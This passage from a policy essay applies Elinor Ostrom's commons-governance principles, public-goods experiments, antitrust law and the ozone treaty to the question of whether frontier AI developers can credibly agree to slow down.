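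In the basic game, eight players divide tokens between a safe market, which pays 5 cents a token, and a shared pool. Each token in the pool pays 23 − X/4 cents, where X is the total number of tokens in it. The group earns the most when the pool holds 36 tokens, which pay 14 cents each. But each player can earn more by adding tokens until everyone has put in 8, and the resulting 64 tokens pay only 7 cents each. Beyond 72 tokens, the pool pays less than the safe market.

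The table gives Ostrom's later summary of how much of the largest possible gain groups achieved when players had 25 tokens each and could easily ruin the pool.

| Rules | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking and no fines | −3% | −3% |
| Discussion before every round | 62% | 62% |
| Fines only | 39% | Improvement wiped out |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |
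| Fines that the players designed themselves | 93% | 90% |

Players had to pay a fee to fine someone else, and they fined each other so often that the cost cancelled the benefit. Some seem to have fined the most cooperative players in revenge. Fines worked much better after a single discussion.

The last row probably overstates the value of designing one's own rules, because groups chose whether to do it, and those that were already more cooperative may have been more willing. Four of the six groups chose to, and the other two broke their agreements 42 percent of the time and achieved 56 percent of the possible gain.

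Discussion alone was enough when the temptation was small. Players with only 10 tokens each got close to the maximum by talking. AI developers face a much larger temptation, so they would probably need penalties as well as discussion.

### Who is inside, who watches and who punishes

The European Union and several American states already have rules that resemble some of Ostrom's principles.

| Principle | Nearest equivalent in late 2026 | Main gap |
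|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Legal thresholds for training compute | Open models and cheaper training |
| Fair, fitting rules | Heavier duties for larger models | Compute is a rough guide to danger |
| A say in the rules | Consultations on EU rules | The public bears most of the risk but has little say |
| Monitoring | Incident reports, outside evaluators | Companies control much of the access |
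| Graduated penalties | EU and state fines | Nothing binds rival states |
| Dispute settlement | Courts, and a planned US-China incident channel | Courts are slow, and none covers rival states |
| The right to organise | Industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum | Competition law may forbid a joint slowdown |
| Nested groups | State laws, EU law, the US-China dialogue | No layer covers every leading developer |

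The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is ten times higher. Neither covers a developer that reaches dangerous capabilities with less computing power. Both also have little effect once anyone can download a model's weights, because regulators cannot recall every copy, whereas the groups Ostrom studied could block access to their shared resources.

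China is the other boundary problem. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper *China Daily* calling the proposed slowdown a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". That is a serious objection under Ostrom's third principle, because a country has less reason to obey limits it didn't help write.

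California gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. The states learn about accidents this way, but not how close a developer is to causing one. Irrigators can see the water level fall, but nobody can measure how much safety margin remains in AI development.

The principle with the highest success rate in the review requires monitors to answer to the people who use the resource. In Taos, the farmers who take the water also suffer when someone takes too much. In AI, a few companies control the danger, but everyone else is exposed to it too. An evaluator that answers mainly to the developers therefore follows the wording of the principle but defeats its purpose.

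New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. It can also order a company to withdraw a model, which matters more than the fines when the prize is large, as in Gan's race.

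Weak outside enforcement can be worse than none. Juan Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran a forest-harvesting game in Colombian villages, where some groups could talk and others faced an imposed limit with a one in 16 chance of inspection. The groups under the limit harvested more.

The White House Accord has the opposite weakness, since the companies agreed to it but nobody enforces it. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter post, notes that the 308-word accord names no auditors, deadlines or penalties.

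### May competitors agree to slow down?

American competition law may prevent AI developers from writing rules together. The Sherman Act forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a coordinated slowdown could count as such an agreement and that existing protections for joint research only partly cover it. In December 2024, federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the agencies took comments on new guidelines until May 2026 but had not yet issued them.

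According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, four people who pay for chatbots have already sued, claiming that the companies agreed to slow down in September and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down alone. They may struggle to prove an agreement because, although the chief executives publicly endorsed an essay, their companies paused at different times or not at all.

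*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former officials have responded sceptically, and that several think the law already allows real safety work. For example, a 2014 policy statement lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't clearly cover agreements about how fast to develop models or when to release them.

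Lawyers disagree about which agreements to slow down AI would be legal. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the companies hurt themselves by talking about slowing down. He says that if they had agreed on safety protocols instead, slower releases would have been a side effect. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output.

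The same article gives an example of why regulators are wary. European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies that agree on a safety standard could make the same mistake by treating it as a maximum.

A law that limits every developer would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be following a statute rather than an agreement among themselves. Even the plaintiffs accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation. In the United States, Hardin's coercion by legislation is therefore legally safer than the self-government Ostrom admired.

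### Small groups and a shared disaster

LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, model how researchers decide whether to follow ethical guidelines. In each group, cooperators pay a share c of what they have. If too few cooperate, everyone in the group loses a fraction m with probability r. People then tend to copy those who earn more. Cooperating pays only if

(chance that one member decides the outcome) × r × m > c.

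Suppose each member has a 50% chance of cooperating, the group needs at least half of its members to cooperate in order to succeed, r × m is 0.5, and c is 0.1.

| Group size | Chance that one member decides the outcome | Expected benefit of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.09 |
| 193, the number of UNESCO member states LaCroix and Mohseni cite | 6% | 0.03 |

Only the group of four gains enough to cover the cost of 0.1. LaCroix and Mohseni concluded that agreements should start small, cost little, remain voluntary and address only a few issues at once. They therefore doubted that UNESCO's global recommendation on AI ethics would achieve much, but suggested it could work better if states filled in the details themselves.

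The model assumes that a disaster affects only the group that failed to cooperate. That fits damage to a laboratory's reputation or research culture, but not a catastrophe that reaches everyone. A few careful laboratories can't protect themselves from a careless rival the way a small village can protect its own pasture.

LaCroix and Mohseni also suggest that overstating the consequences of failure may do less harm than understating them. Acting on this would be risky for AI companies, because critics already accuse them of exaggerating danger to win an exemption.

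*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies Ostrom's principles more directly. It treats training data, model weights and computing power as resources that communities could govern through trusts, cooperatives or licences. This approach suits a shared dataset well because the group can decide who its members are and write terms of use.

*From Firms to Computation* (2025) interprets Ostrom's principles through evolutionary theory. Cooperation spreads when cooperative groups outperform others by enough to offset the advantage that selfish members have within each group, and Ostrom's principles reduce that advantage. With AI, however, competition between groups is itself the danger, so better cooperation inside a company or a country could help it race faster.

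### When there is no second round

The groups Ostrom studied could try a rule, see the water run low and change the rule before the next season. Her case for local control rests partly on having many groups experiment at once, so that some can learn from others' failures. This kind of trial and error doesn't work for AI if a single failure could be a catastrophe for every group.

Penalties that start small are particularly unsuitable for AI. Suppose each breach of a safety rule has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a developer stops only after its third penalty. Five such developers would commit 15 breaches, with about a 14 percent chance of catastrophe. If the first penalty stopped each of them, the chance would be about 5 percent. A regulator that had to approve large training runs in advance could prevent some of the breaches.

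Small penalties still suit late incident reports and poor security, because a company can repair these before they cause a disaster.

### The ozone treaty as a test of scale

Supporters of nested rules can point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and together they have phased out about 99 percent of these chemicals. The treaty sets limits for countries, each country licenses its own companies, and the parties meet regularly to tighten the limits.

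The treaty also solved two problems that weaken AI agreements. First, it restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join. If joining costs a country 2 and losing this trade costs it 3, the country does better to join once its main trading partners have. The restrictions can therefore turn a social dilemma into an assurance game. Second, the treaty gave developing countries about ten extra years to comply and created a fund to cover their costs.

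Monitoring worked even when a country's own reports were wrong. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Air measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. After the authorities cracked down, emissions fell again.

| | Taos ditch | Ozone layer | Limit on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is use rival? | Yes | Protection isn't, but the atmosphere can absorb only so much | Safety isn't, but a lead is |
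| Can anyone exclude users? | Yes, by closing a gate | No, though trade rules can penalise outsiders | Not from safety, but exporters can withhold chips |
| Does restraint benefit others who would rather not restrain themselves? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcement, or a quarrel over power? | Enforcement cures it | Enforcement cures it | Enforcement cures the accident risk, but not the quarrel over who leads |

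Trade restrictions are the easiest of these rules to apply to AI, because advanced chips come from very few suppliers. A group of countries could sell these chips only to states that accept inspections. Monitoring is harder to copy, because a secret training run leaves no trace in the air that other countries can measure, and the world may not have six years to detect one.

The ozone treaty was also politically easier to agree on. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest could profit from selling substitutes. No government expected CFCs to give it power over its rivals, so rich countries lost little by letting poorer ones use them for an extra decade. An American government that thinks AI will decide the balance of power would not offer China ten extra years of unrestricted development.
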